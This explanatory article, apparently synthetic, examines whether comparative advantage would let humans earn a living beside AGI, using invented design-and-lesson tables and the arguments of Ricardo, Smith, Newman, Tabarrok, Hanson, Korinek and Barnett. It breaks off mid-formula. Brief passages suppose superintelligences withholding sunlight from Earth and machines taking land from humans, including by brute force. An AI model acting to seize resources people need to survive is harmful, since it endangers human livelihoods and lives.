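# Sharing resources between humans and digital minds: when comparative advantage gives humans a living and when it does not

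## Comparative advantage, subsistence and the upkeep of minds

Comparative advantage is the principle that two producers can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. The English economist David Ricardo explained it in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) with an example of trade between two countries. Economists and AI researchers argue about whether it would also hold between people and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of work a human can. If it did, people would still have something worth selling, no matter how much better the AI was at every kind of work.

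Even if comparative advantage keeps humans employable, they may not earn enough to live on. Anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage, as Matthew Barnett points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), but that wage may not buy enough calories. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines which producer should do which task to maximize total output, but not what anyone earns for doing it.

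Something like this has already happened in trade between humans. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Amartya Sen examined what different workers could buy during the Bengal famine of 1943. In the market at Bolpur that summer, a haircut bought less than a fifth of the rice it had bought in December 1941, though barbers were presumably as productive as before. Unskilled farm labourers nearby earned about 35% more money a day in May 1943 than in December 1941, but the price of rice had risen more than fivefold, so a day's work bought about a quarter as much. The war economy had raised other people's incomes, and Calcutta's greater buying power drew grain out of the countryside. Sen blamed this rather than an overall shortage of food in Bengal, which was the usual explanation. Peasants and share-croppers, who earned their income in rice, became destitute at less than a third of the labourers' rate.

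### What a mind needs to keep going

Upkeep means the resources that keep a human worker alive or a digital worker running. A human needs food, water, shelter and warmth, as well as land to grow the food and energy to transport and cook it. An AI needs chips, electricity, cooling and a building to house the hardware.

Human upkeep has a hard minimum, subsistence, which is the least a person can survive on. Economists have often drawn the line higher. In Ricardo's chapter on wages, the "natural price" of labour is the wage that lets workers support themselves and raise just enough children to keep their numbers steady, and it depends heavily on custom. He wrote that an English labourer would think his wage too low if it bought only potatoes and a mud cabin, though people in other countries got by on that. A wage too low for bare survival is therefore worse than one that only falls short of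 Ricardo's natural price.

An AI's upkeep is more flexible than a person's. A person without food dies within weeks, while a program that loses power can restart from a stored copy, and engineers can cut its running costs by designing better chips. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) expect the hardware for a digital mind to eventually cost much less than supporting a human brain and body. A digital mind is an AI system or an emulated brain (a working computer model of a particular brain) that acts on its own goals and may have interests that matter morally. Digital minds would also be easy to copy, so with enough hardware their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population would in several centuries. The discussion below uses the term "AI" because the wage calculations are the same whether or not an AI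 has interests of its own.

### The law in one table

Suppose there are only two things to make, designs and lessons. The figures here are invented.

| Producer | Designs in an hour | Lessons in an hour | Cost of one lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 designs |
| Human | 1 | 2 | half a design |

The AI has an absolute advantage in both designs and lessons, since it produces a hundred times as many designs per hour as the human and ten times as many lessons. The last column gives the opportunity cost of a lesson, which is the value of the best alternative use of the same time. An AI that teaches for an hour gives 20 lessons and forgoes 100 designs, or 5 designs per lesson. A human who teaches for an hour gives 2 lessons and forgoes 1 design, or half a design per lesson. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make at a lower opportunity cost than the other producer.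 The human therefore has a comparative advantage in lessons. The AI has one in designs, since it forgoes a fifth of a lesson for each design, while the human forgoes two lessons.

If buyers want more lessons than humans can give, AIs supply the rest, and a lesson sells for 5 designs. If the price rose to 6, an hour of AI teaching would bring in 120 designs, compared with 100 from designing, so AIs would move into teaching until the price fell back to 5. If it dropped to 4, AIs would leave teaching, and the shortage of lessons would push the price back up. Trade therefore lets a human earn 10 designs an hour by teaching, instead of 1 by designing, even though an AI teaches ten times as fast.

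That is the best case for the human. If human teachers can meet the demand for lessons by themselves, the price of a lesson can fall below 5 designs, to as little as half a design, where teaching pays no better than designing. So the human wage is between 1 and 10 designs an hour.

How much a human can earn also depends on which tasks the AI gets better at. If it becomes ten times better at both tasks, it still gives up 5 designs for each lesson it teaches, so the human still earns up to 10 an hour while the AI earns 1,000. But if the AI improves only at teaching, from 20 lessons an hour to 50, it gives up only 2 designs per lesson, and the most a human can earn by teaching drops to 4 an hour.

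The table therefore does contain some information about pay, rather more than *On comparative advantage and AGI* allows. A human who teaches for eight hours at the top rate earns 80 designs, while eight hours of designing would produce only 8. If a day's subsistence costs 60 designs, the human can live, but only by trading. If it costs 100, the human starves, even though the comparative advantage in lessons and the price of a lesson are the same. The table doesn't include the cost of subsistence, which may depend on how much land and energy AI is using.

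### What Ricardo took for granted

In Ricardo's own example, England trades cloth for Portuguese wine. The cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year in England and 90 in Portugal; the wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Morales Meoqui, following Ruffin, reads these as the numbers of men needed to make the quantities the two countries actually exchange, rather than as labour per unit. On that reading, England uses the work of 100 men to make cloth and gets wine that would have taken 120, while Portugal uses the work of 80 to make wine and gets cloth that would have taken 90.

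Ricardo argues that Portugal doesn't make both wine and cloth, despite being better at both, because capital and labour don't readily cross borders. They do move readily within a country, so if profits were higher in Yorkshire than in London, capital would soon move to Yorkshire. But he thought owners were reluctant to move their capital abroad because they feared for its safety and disliked leaving home. Without that reluctance, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would benefit from moving the English capital and labour to Portugal and making both goods there. *Ricardian model* (2003), a modern textbook presentation in slides, restates this as a list of conditions: labour is the only input, each country has a fixed supply of it, and none of it moves abroad.

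AI strains all of these conditions, including the fixed supply. At any given moment, the number of chips limits the amount of AI labour. Noah Smith builds his case for human wages on limits of this kind in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion. But companies can make more chips. Shulman and Bostrom consider what happens if companies keep making chips and copying minds to run on them until a mind earns no more than it costs to produce and run. With natural resources as the limiting factor, wages would then drop towards "machine subsistence levels", which might not keep a human alive.

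In Ricardo's account, human wages have a floor. When pay falls below the natural price of labour, hardship reduces the number of workers until labour becomes scarce and pay recovers. Barnett argues that this floor fails once AI can fully substitute for people, because the number of workers no longer has to fall when humans can't afford to eat. The floor is then the cost of the energy needed to run an AI.

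The condition that labour stays put also fails, but moving would not make human workers as productive as AIs. In Ricardo's example the advantage comes from the place, so an English clothworker who moved to Portugal could expect to produce cloth at something like the Portuguese rate. Capital, land and electricity can shift from human workers to data centres, but a human who follows them remains as slow as before, because the advantage belongs to the AI itself.

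Comparative advantage also rests on a deeper assumption, too basic to appear on the textbook list, that everyone's labour will continue to exist. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points this out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, noting that it isn't always profitable to pay a horse enough hay to live on. He makes the point polemically, but economists had already made it formally. In *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, Coles and Hammond (1986) observed that the standard theory of competitive markets assumes everybody could survive without trading. Trade can't leave anyone worse off than that, so in the theory everybody survives. Coles and Hammond dropped the assumption and worked out what a perfectly competitive market would do.

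Their example is a population of farmers who differ only in how much land they own. In a version with invented numbers, there are 100 people, of whom fifty own 16 acres each and fifty own nothing. Growing a sack of grain takes one acre and one day's work. Each person can work 10 days in the season and needs 5 sacks to survive it. The 800 acres can use 800 days of work, enough for 80 people, but all 100 want work. The wage falls to half a sack a day, at which a landless person working all 10 days earns exactly 5 sacks. It can't fall further because a landless person couldn't survive on less. The fifty owners and thirty of the landless work, and the other twenty starve. The harvest is 800 sacks, although 500 would have fed everyone, and each owner has 13 sacks after wages.

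The outcome involves no monopoly or fraud, and it is efficient in the economist's sense that no change could help one person without hurting another. Starvation therefore does not necessarily mean that a market has broken down. In Coles and Hammond's example, redistributing land would save everyone, as would a payment to each person funded from income tax, but food subsidies would not raise the number of survivors. Their model is very simple, with one crop and fixed proportions of land and labour, so we can't use it to estimate how likely such an outcome is.

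### Three senses of "cheap to keep"

People disagree about whether humans would be cheap or ruinously expensive to support in a world of advanced AI. Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three different comparisons.

The simplest comparison is between a human's upkeep and what that human produces. A teacher who earns 80 designs a day and needs 60 to live is cheap to keep in this sense, because she covers her own upkeep and has 20 left over.

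Upkeep can also be small compared with the whole economy. Yudkowsky imagines superintelligences, AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, that enclose the Sun in a shell of solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce the energy they collect by about one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77. By this measure, supporting humanity would take almost none of the superintelligences' resources, even if no human ever worked again.

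The remaining comparison is between keeping a human and using the same resources to run AI. Ricardo's chapter on machinery contains an early version, with horses in place of AI. A farmer employs a hundred men. He finds that feeding horses with the food of fifty of them would bring him a larger return, even after interest on the price of the horses, so it pays him to switch. This can be true even if the fifty men produced more than they ate, because the horses make better use of the food. Ricardo added that the men might find other work, in manufacturing or as servants, if the farm's output grew enough.

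Horses later lost out by the same comparison. Smith notes that their feed had been getting cheaper, but they also took up city land for stables and a good deal of human labor. Once motor vehicles arrived, the land and the labor were worth more in other uses.

These comparisons can give different results for the same person. The teacher's food is worth 60 designs, but the land and energy used to produce it might be able to run an AI that makes 100. If the owners of those resources are free to sell to the highest bidder, the price of her food will rise towards 100 designs, and her output will no longer cover it. If law or ownership keeps the resources off the market, she can go on supporting herself indefinitely, although an AI would have produced more with them.

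The argument over the Sun shows how easily people switch from one meaning to another. Those who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large are relying on humanity's share of it being tiny. Yudkowsky answers that $77 worth of sunlight would probably make more of what a superintelligence wants if the superintelligence used it directly. Both claims can be true of the same sunlight. He accepts that keeping people alive would be easy for an AI that wanted to, since a human body runs on about 100 watts and all of humanity on about 800 gigawatts. The tiny share is therefore a good reason to think that charity or a tax could support everyone, but it gives an owner who wants only the highest return no reason to give up the $77. The teacher buying her own food can't rely on either figure, because her 80 designs have to cover the bill.

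## The view that humans will keep well-paid work

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks that someone like the teacher could end up well paid. In a Noahpinion post of March 2024, he accepted that AI may one day beat people at every conceivable task, but argued that most people could still have good jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024. Many readers took this as a guarantee. When Smith reposted the piece in 2026, he explained that he had only called this outcome possible, and that one thing that could make it happen was a limit on AI that did not also limit humans. A shortage of chips is one such AI-specific limit, because AI needs chips to run and people don't.

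### The doctor and the engineer

Smith begins with a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. He still employs the secretary because his time is limited and typing would leave him less of it for making deals. Smith argues that the same reasoning applies to AI. However fast companies build computers, the world has a finite amount of compute (processing power) at any given time, and somebody has to decide what to use it for.

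In Smith's example, a gigaflop of compute can run an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the human can make at something else, which Smith assumes is much less than $200. So the human gets the job, even though the AI is five times better at it.

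The economist Josh Hendrickson has written this reasoning as a general rule. In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026), he calls the wage *w* and the price of a unit of compute *c*. *L(j)* is how much of task *j* a worker gets done, and *A(j)* is how much a unit of compute gets done. A human should do the task whenever

*w / L(j) < c / A(j)*,

which means whenever the human costs less per unit of output. Suppose that Smith's AI doctor provides five units of care per gigaflop, the human provides one an hour, and a gigaflop costs $2,000. Care from the AI then costs $400 a unit, and the human is cheaper at any wage below that.

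Hendrickson also argues that as AI improves at everything, firms want more compute and less labour, so *c* rises relative to *w* until humans are again the cheaper choice for some tasks. Making more copies of the AI doesn't prevent this, because the copies also need compute, which raises its price. The reasoning holds, but humans stay employed because their wages fall relative to the cost of compute. Hendrickson acknowledges that comparative advantage is little comfort if everyone ends up at subsistence.

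### Could AI become too cheap for this to matter?

Smith argues on Noahpinion that no amount of abundance would make comparative advantage irrelevant, in reply to technologists who often tell him he underestimates how cheap compute will get. AI may cost almost nothing to run, but using it still has an opportunity cost. More AI makes society richer, and the extra spending raises the price of whatever AI does most productively. This raises the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else, and Smith concludes that it will keep rising without limit.

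He is right that it can't fall to zero while compute is scarce, but whether it keeps rising depends on what one more gigaflop can earn, which can fall even while total output grows. The billionth AI engineer will probably have less useful work to do than the first. If another gigaflop of engineering earned only $500, owners would move compute into medicine until care cost $100 a unit, and the human doctor could charge no more than that. Her pay avoids falling only if demand for AI's work grows at least as fast as the supply of compute.

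The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo gives a formal version of this result in Restrepo (2025). In his model, as compute expands, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Wages could still be good, because a tiny share of an enormous economy can be a lot of money.

Smith expects the economy to be enormous. If output per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. American output per person was roughly $85,000 in 2024. It would take about 26 years to reach $10 million if it grew by 20% a year, or 50 years at 10%. But if an AI cuts hair equally well for $5, most customers will presumably choose the AI, however rich they are. Human hairdressers can charge $300 only if AI is too valuable elsewhere to cut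 hair, or if customers want a human.

### Why compute and not energy

Smith's argument depends on compute being scarce in a way that doesn't affect humans. His evidence is Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices haven't changed much, so he infers that something else must be making the factories more expensive, and that nobody can divert it from human consumption to make chips.

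Energy is different, because humans need it too. Smith accepts that if companies could make more compute just by using more energy, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to produce more AI. AI owners might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel, electricity, manufactured goods or even food. He gives two examples of markets moving local resources to distant, richer buyers. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short. Historians think growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

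Smith doubts that governments would let this happen to people. They could tax the owners of AI or limit the resources it uses. In the 2026 repost, he describes his original post as a case for some limit on data centres. Such a limit would make energy work like compute. If data centres could use only a fixed amount of electricity, their owners couldn't outbid households for the rest, no matter how valuable AI became. The limit would also have to cover land, as Smith recognizes, and probably apply to robots and chip factories, since they use energy and land that people need.

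By 2026 Smith was treating the exception as the main danger. In *AI's big messaging pivot*, published that May, he wrote that the economic value of comparative advantage goes "down and down" as data centres compete with humans for land, food and energy. But he opposes an immediate ban on data centres. New York paused data centre construction in July 2026 and Texas followed in August. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, he warned that if bans spread across the country, they would cut off the main source of American growth, and people would lose jobs and retirement savings. He still thinks limiting the physical resources devoted to AI would be good in the long run.

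### Newman's objections

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who blogs about AI, questioned whether compute would stay scarce. He emailed Smith in March 2024, and their correspondence appears in Newman's *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman accepted that compute is limited at any given moment, but he thought that over a longer period, the obvious choice for a ruler who cared only about material wealth was to put everything into building more chip factories. A farm robot could clear land for a factory, solar panels could replace crops, and the electricity that lights people's homes could power the construction. Hiring a human frees some AI for better work today, but the resources that keep the human alive could have gone into making more AI.

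Newman also doubted that Rock's law would prevent this, because the world can keep building factories even if each one costs more, and companies can build more of the previous kind if the newest becomes too expensive. Smith agreed. When Newman asked whether investment would eventually make it easier to turn energy into compute, Smith said he didn't know, because it depended on the technology. If it did become easier, he thought limiting the energy used by data centres would be enough to protect human jobs. He also suggested that governments take over natural resources and share the proceeds with the public.

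Smith and Newman ended up agreeing on most of this. Humans would have plenty of work if there were a natural limit on making more AI or if governments imposed one. If governments shared out the wealth instead, people might not need jobs. Without any of these, much of the population could become destitute, though both thought this avoidable. Smith added that it would happen only if AI replaced every human skill. Newman didn't expect a serious natural limit, and without one, well-paid work depends on what governments do. He had made this point before the emails in a blog post, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, where he wrote that Smith had moved from economics to politics by relying on societies not letting people starve.

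That post also raised a practical problem that Smith's replies in the emails don't address. For many jobs, an AI could finish the work in less time than it takes to explain it to a person. The employer also has to find someone and agree on a price. On Smith's own figures, a little supervision would cancel the benefit. If an AI had to spend a tenth of a gigaflop briefing the human and checking the results, that would use up $200 of engineering, which is all the human's hour is worth. If the AI's best alternative rose to $20,000, a hundredth of a gigaflop would be enough. So the rising opportunity cost that Smith relies on also makes supervising people more expensive relative to their work, unless that work becomes more valuable at the same rate. Waiting for a slow human to finish adds to the AI's costs.

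This objection is strongest for work inside companies that AI mostly runs. It applies less to a human doctor, for example, because a patient can explain the symptoms to the doctor directly, without using any of an AI's time.

Newman's point about quality does apply to the doctor. Newman wouldn't want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. The human can't make up for lower quality by working longer, because five mediocre operations don't add up to one good one. Suppose that Smith's $1,000 and $200 are what a patient would pay for one appointment with the AI or the human. If compute costs $2,000 a gigaflop, the AI appointment isn't worth buying. But if the price falls to $700, the patient gains $300 by choosing the AI, while even a free human appointment would be worth only $200. The human doctor would then have to find other work. A human may also waste expensive equipment.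 In Newman's example, a company won't want to give a human a delivery van if AIs have become much safer drivers.

Newman also worried that human jobs would change faster than people could retrain. Smith shares this concern. On Noahpinion, he imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years before rising opportunity costs make it a human job again. By then, medical schools would have withered.

### Tabarrok's three reasons

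Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, relies less on a shortage of compute. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), he argues that human wages can stay high because humans and AI are imperfect substitutes, because capital and technology will make people more productive, and because the humans who own AI will spend their profits on things that other humans can make.

Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. If AIs and humans were perfect substitutes, an AI that could replace ten programmers could also replace ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Tabarrok thinks this is unlikely, since an AI might do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists. Economists find that even workers with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes. When the rates differ, adding more AI raises what a human can physically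 produce, because people and AIs can each specialize. But Tabarrok accepts that wages may still fall, because automation may lower the prices of the things humans produce by more than human output rises.

His second reason is meant to cover that gap. Food has become far cheaper, but farmers still make a living because technology lets each of them grow much more. Horses couldn't benefit in the same way because they can't drive tractors. Tabarrok now gives this factor more weight than comparative advantage. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, published a month earlier, he noted that wages kept rising even as the supply of human labour grew enormously. He first attributed this to specialization between more and less skilled workers, but now attributes most of it to technology and capital.

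Readers on the forum LessWrong replied that the comparison with past human workers fails because AI is so easy to copy. One estimated that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Others pointed out that a tool can be an imperfect substitute and still be the better choice for every task. If an engine has 100 times a horse's power and only ten times its torque, a buyer will choose the engine for both. This criticism is fair if engines are cheap and plentiful. Different rates of substitution help humans only if something, such as Smith's AI-specific limit, keeps AI expensive enough for them to compete.

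Tabarrok's third reason is that when automation makes some things almost free, people tend to spend the savings elsewhere. Google, for example, saves its users a lot of work, and they spend the gains on things like healthcare and tips for restaurant staff. He expects humans to adapt to whatever the owners of AI want to buy, perhaps by running companies staffed by AIs.

Tabarrok calls all this plausible and supported by history, but "not a mathematical deduction". It could fail if robots improved greatly while AI's intelligence stagnated, because robots would then compete for many human jobs without bringing much new technology or wealth. It could also fail if people spent most of their lives in virtual reality and most of their income on status goods that only AI could make.

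So far, the job figures fit the optimists' expectations. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026), Smith reported that employment among Americans of prime working age was near its record high. Software developers were a growing share of the workforce, even though AI wrote more of their code. Their new tasks were deciding what the AI should build, and checking and integrating the results.

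These figures are weak evidence about a world where AI is better at everything, because humans still do things today that AI can't. Smith himself directs readers to a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which human work complements machines until machines take over the last task. Wages then suddenly collapse, though not to zero, so a strong job market would not rule out a collapse soon after.

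### Paying for a human

Some customers may value having a human do the work. Their demand for human work doesn't depend on comparative advantage, because even with unlimited compute, an AI couldn't provide a service whose appeal is that a person provides it. Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, treats such preferences as a separate reason why human work might survive. People admire the Sistine Chapel ceiling partly because a human painted it. Chess became more popular after computers surpassed the best players, because fans like to see how far a human can go. But fans mostly want to watch the best players, so the popularity of chess is weak evidence about what an average person could earn.

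The economist Alex Imas expects such preferences to support a large part of the economy. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), he calls it the "relational sector", where the human is part of what the customer buys. His examples include nurses, therapists, teachers and live performers. As AI makes other things cheap, he expects spending and jobs to move into this sector, much as workers once left farms for factories and offices.

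Some of Imas's evidence comes from experiments on exclusivity. According to Fortune (2026), he and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for the same good after learning that a random group of others couldn't buy it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, he found that AI involvement in making a good greatly reduced this premium, because people saw AI-made goods as easy to reproduce. This suggests that human-made goods can command higher prices, but partly because other people can't have them.

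A market experiment with games, *Creative destruction* (2026), found no such preference for human work. When players didn't know who had designed the games, they would pay 6.8 cents more for AI-designed ones. When the experimenters made the designer's identity very clear, the difference was 6.0 cents, a drop that may have been due to chance. People can enjoy a game without meeting its designer, so the experiment is a better test of Tabarrok's "hand-made" luxury goods than of nursing or teaching. Smith has doubts about services as well. In *AI's big messaging pivot*, he notes that some people already pay extra for a driverless Waymo taxi to avoid dealing with a human driver. He suspects that children who grow up with AI tutors and companions will care less about human contact.

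Even if people continue to prefer human workers, they need money to hire them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Imas whether humans serving other humans could ever be a big part of an economy where AI does all the physical work. If people only pay one another for haircuts and lessons, that spending doesn't bring in the money they need to buy food from AI-run farms. Someone among them has to own land, shares in AI or something else that AI's owners want. Even workers whose customers want a human can't make a living if food becomes too expensive, as happened to barbers in Bolpur in 1943.

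## The view that humans may keep work but not earn a living

Some economists and AI researchers expect humans to remain employable after AGI without earning enough to live on. Barnett estimated the probability of this in 2025, but the economist Robin Hanson had already modeled it in 1998, as had Anton Korinek in 2018. None of them disputes comparative advantage, but they also account for the cost of maintaining each worker, which the table of designs and lessons leaves out.

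### Adding energy to the table

Suppose an AI uses 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) for each hour it works. A human needs 10 kWh per working hour for food, heating and housing, including while she sleeps. These figures are invented, like the rest of the table. An AI still makes 100 designs or 20 lessons an hour, and AIs still supply some of the lessons. A lesson therefore sells for 5 designs, and a human teacher earns 10 designs an hour.

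In the first case, the number of AI-hours is fixed because the supply of chips is limited. Every chip is already running, so AI owners have no use for more energy, and energy sells for half a design per kWh. For each hour she works, the teacher earns 10 designs and spends 5 on upkeep, so she has 5 left over. An AI-hour brings in 100 designs and uses energy worth half a design, and the chip's owner keeps the rest.

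Now suppose chips have become so cheap that anyone can run more AIs just by buying more energy. One kWh runs an AI for an hour, in which it makes 100 designs. As long as a kWh costs less than 100 designs, people can profit by buying energy to run more AIs, so they bid the price up to 100 designs per kWh.

| | Fixed number of AI-hours | Energy freely turned into AI-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 1 kWh | half a design | 100 designs |
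| Human wage for an hour | 10 designs | 10 designs |
| Human upkeep per working hour | 5 designs | 1,000 designs |
| Wage as a share of upkeep | 200% | 1% |

In both columns, the teacher has a comparative advantage in lessons, a lesson sells for 5 designs, and she can find as much work as she wants. But in the second column she earns 1% of subsistence.

Reality would probably fall between the two, with chips that cost something but that companies can keep making. The teacher can just survive if energy costs 1 design per kWh. For the price to stay that low, chips or other things that only AI needs would have to take up 99 of the 100 designs that an AI-hour brings in, which is almost the entire cost of running an AI. Smith's case for well-paid work relies on an AI-specific limit of this kind.

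### When a wage covers upkeep

The same reasoning gives a general condition for survival, assuming that markets are competitive, energy is the only input to both AI work and human upkeep, and AI supplies at least some of every good.

Under competition, whatever an AI makes in an hour sells for the cost of the energy it uses in that hour. If it sold for more, people would run more AIs until the price fell. A human who makes a tenth as much as an AI therefore earns a tenth of the AI's energy bill. To live, she has to pay her own energy bill out of that. The price of energy affects both bills equally, so it cancels out, and she can live on her wage only if, in her best task,

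*human output / AI output ≥ human upkeep / AI upkeep*,

with everything measured per working hour. The teacher gives 2 lessons to the AI's 20, so the left side is 0.1. She needs 10 kWh to the AI's 1, so the right side is 10. She falls short by a factor of 100.

To earn a living, she has to match the AI's output per kWh in at least one task. She gives 0.2 lessons per kWh and the AI gives 20. Comparative advantage determines which task she does, but her living standard depends on how much she produces from each unit of the shared input. Living more frugally would not be enough, because she would have to get by on 0.1 kWh per working hour. A human body alone, running on 100 watts around the clock, uses 0.3 kWh for each hour of an eight-hour working day.

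More energy wouldn't help her either, because new power stations would run more AIs and a kWh would still be worth 100 designs. Better AI would make things worse. If AI became ten times better at both tasks, her wage would stay at 10 designs an hour, as it did in the original table. But a kWh would be worth 1,000 designs, so her wage would cover only a thousandth of her upkeep.

The assumption that AI supplies some of every good is consistent with comparative advantage. England and Portugal each specialize completely in Ricardo's example, but *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) points out that this isn't a general rule. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price. AI would be the large country here. The assumption also favors the teacher, because the price of lessons would be lower if humans could meet the whole demand for them. It does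 not apply to work that customers will accept only from a human.

Restrepo proves that AGI can't reduce the total wages of human workers if production doesn't depend on finite resources, such as land and energy, that they must share with AI. If some of the workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they did before. The market has to pay them at least as much as they could make there, because otherwise moving them would increase total output, which a competitive economy has already maximized. Restrepo notes that the argument fails when production also needs those shared resources, since the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He thinks any fall in wages would be limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy.

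Tools can be a shared input too. The blog post *Wages under superintelligence* considers a superintelligence that gets more out of each unit of capital than humans do, in every task. It would outbid humans for machines and equipment, leaving them only what they could earn with their bare hands, even if the economy was building new capital rapidly. One reader objected that people could leave this economy and live like the Amish. That might work, but they would need farmland, as the Amish have, and AI owners might also want it.

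The energy example also shows that a person can be "cheap to keep" in one of the three senses but not in another. If the government reserves energy for households at half a design per kWh, the teacher pays her bills and has 5 designs left, although AI owners would have given 1,000 designs for the energy she uses.

Whether a human can pay for her upkeep doesn't depend on how much of the whole economy it takes. If AIs used a million times as much energy as humanity, supporting every human would take a negligible part of the total, yet each human would still earn only 1% of her upkeep. In a village of subsistence farmers, by contrast, upkeep takes nearly everything the village produces, but the farmers can all feed themselves.

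### Hanson's cheap machines

Hanson showed that wages could collapse even without a shortage of energy. He announced his model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) and set it out in a later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

In the model, a computer that does one job well makes all the other jobs more valuable, which raises the wages of the people doing them. But a computer can also take over a person's job. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs where they are strongest, and human wages rise with output. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs, and human wages can then fall.

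Once it is profitable to build machines that can do a person's work, investors keep building them until a machine earns just enough to cover the cost of owning it. That cost is the interest on its price, plus the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. A human who does the same work can't earn more than the machine.

Suppose such a machine costs $1 million and the interest rate is 5%. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which means the machine loses value at a rate of about 35% a year. Owning it therefore costs about $400,000 a year, and a human can earn that much too. Twenty years later, the same machine costs about $1,000, and the human wage is about $400 a year.

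Hanson then makes the model more realistic by letting the human advantage over machines vary by job. Machines take the jobs where this advantage is smallest. The human wage equals the machine wage multiplied by the human advantage in the job on the border between human and machine work. If humans are three times as productive as machines in that job, they earn three times as much. This multiple is the left side of the survival condition. If it has an upper limit, human wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. Human wages could keep rising only if the human advantage grew quickly enough, and without limit, as machines took over the last few jobs.

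The change could also be fast. In one of Hanson's examples, the human advantage is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the ranking as in a job one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, then machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in four years.

Wages fall in this model while the economy booms. With what Hanson considers conservative figures, world output grows by 4.3% a year before machines replace human labour and by 45% a year afterwards. The number of machines grows even faster, so output per worker, human or machine, keeps falling. Hanson writes that wages could fall below human subsistence if machines can subsist on less, but that human incomes could still rise rapidly if people kept a constant share of the capital. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *What the Future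 Holds*, restated Hanson's view as a prediction that humans will consume well above subsistence, while the machines that vastly outnumber them earn only enough to keep running.

The collapse in wages depends on computers continuing to get cheaper, no matter how many of them people build. If chips ran short, computer prices would stop falling, and so would human wages. An energy shortage would also keep computers expensive to run, but it would raise the cost of keeping humans alive too.

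### Korinek's return of Malthus

Korinek (2018) puts the shared input at the centre of his model. The paper's title, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, refers to the English economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until people have only enough to survive.

Korinek describes humans and machines in the same terms. Both take in resources and supply labour. Each multiplies if it gets more than it needs to subsist and dwindles if it gets less. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, "but the basic economic function is the same." Both also depend on something in fixed supply, such as land or energy.

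In his simplest example, a machine can do any work a human can, and the important number for each is its output divided by its subsistence. Suppose a fifth of all income goes to landowners as rent. In an economy with only humans, people get four fifths of their subsistence from wages and the rest from rent. A machine that owns no land has to live on wages alone, which it can do once its output per unit of subsistence is at least 25% higher than a human's.

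Beyond that point, machines can be very good for humans if humans own all the land. The machines then work for their bare upkeep, humans collect the rent, and the economy supports more people than it could without machines. Korinek says one could think of humans as owning the machines, or of the machines as "emancipated but broke". With the figures from the energy example, wages would cover 1% of human subsistence, and rent would have to cover the other 99%. If machines owned the land instead, the same technology would support a large population of machines and no humans.

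Korinek then lets machines become more productive indefinitely. Human wages and population both shrink towards zero, except in three cases. In the first, humans keep all the rent, which he describes as machines having no property rights. In the second, machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into human consumption. In the third, machines can't do without something that only human labour can produce. AGI would rule out the third case, because by definition it can do every kind of human work. Humans would then depend on owning resources or on needing different resources from those machines use.

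Machines could acquire the land within the ordinary system of property rights. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, notes that they could accumulate resources this way because they are more productive or more patient than humans. He also lists ways they could do it outside that system, including brute force.

The population half of the model describes modern humans poorly, since they tend to have fewer children as they get richer. But the fall in wages doesn't depend on human birth rates. It requires only that the number of machines grows whenever another machine would pay for itself, which seems likely if companies are free to build them.

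Korinek also pointed to possible early signs in the 2018 economy, such as rising wages for programmers and rising land prices in Silicon Valley. These are weak evidence, because any booming industry bids up the price of what it uses.

### Barnett's growth argument

Barnett gets to the same conclusion from a standard formula for economic output:

*Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c*.

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land, which stands for any resource that investment can't increase. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. This is because a second, identical Earth would produce as much as the first. Investors can add capital, and labour in the form of AIs, but they can't add land.

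In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from adding one more worker. In this formula, that is

*a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b · W^c*.
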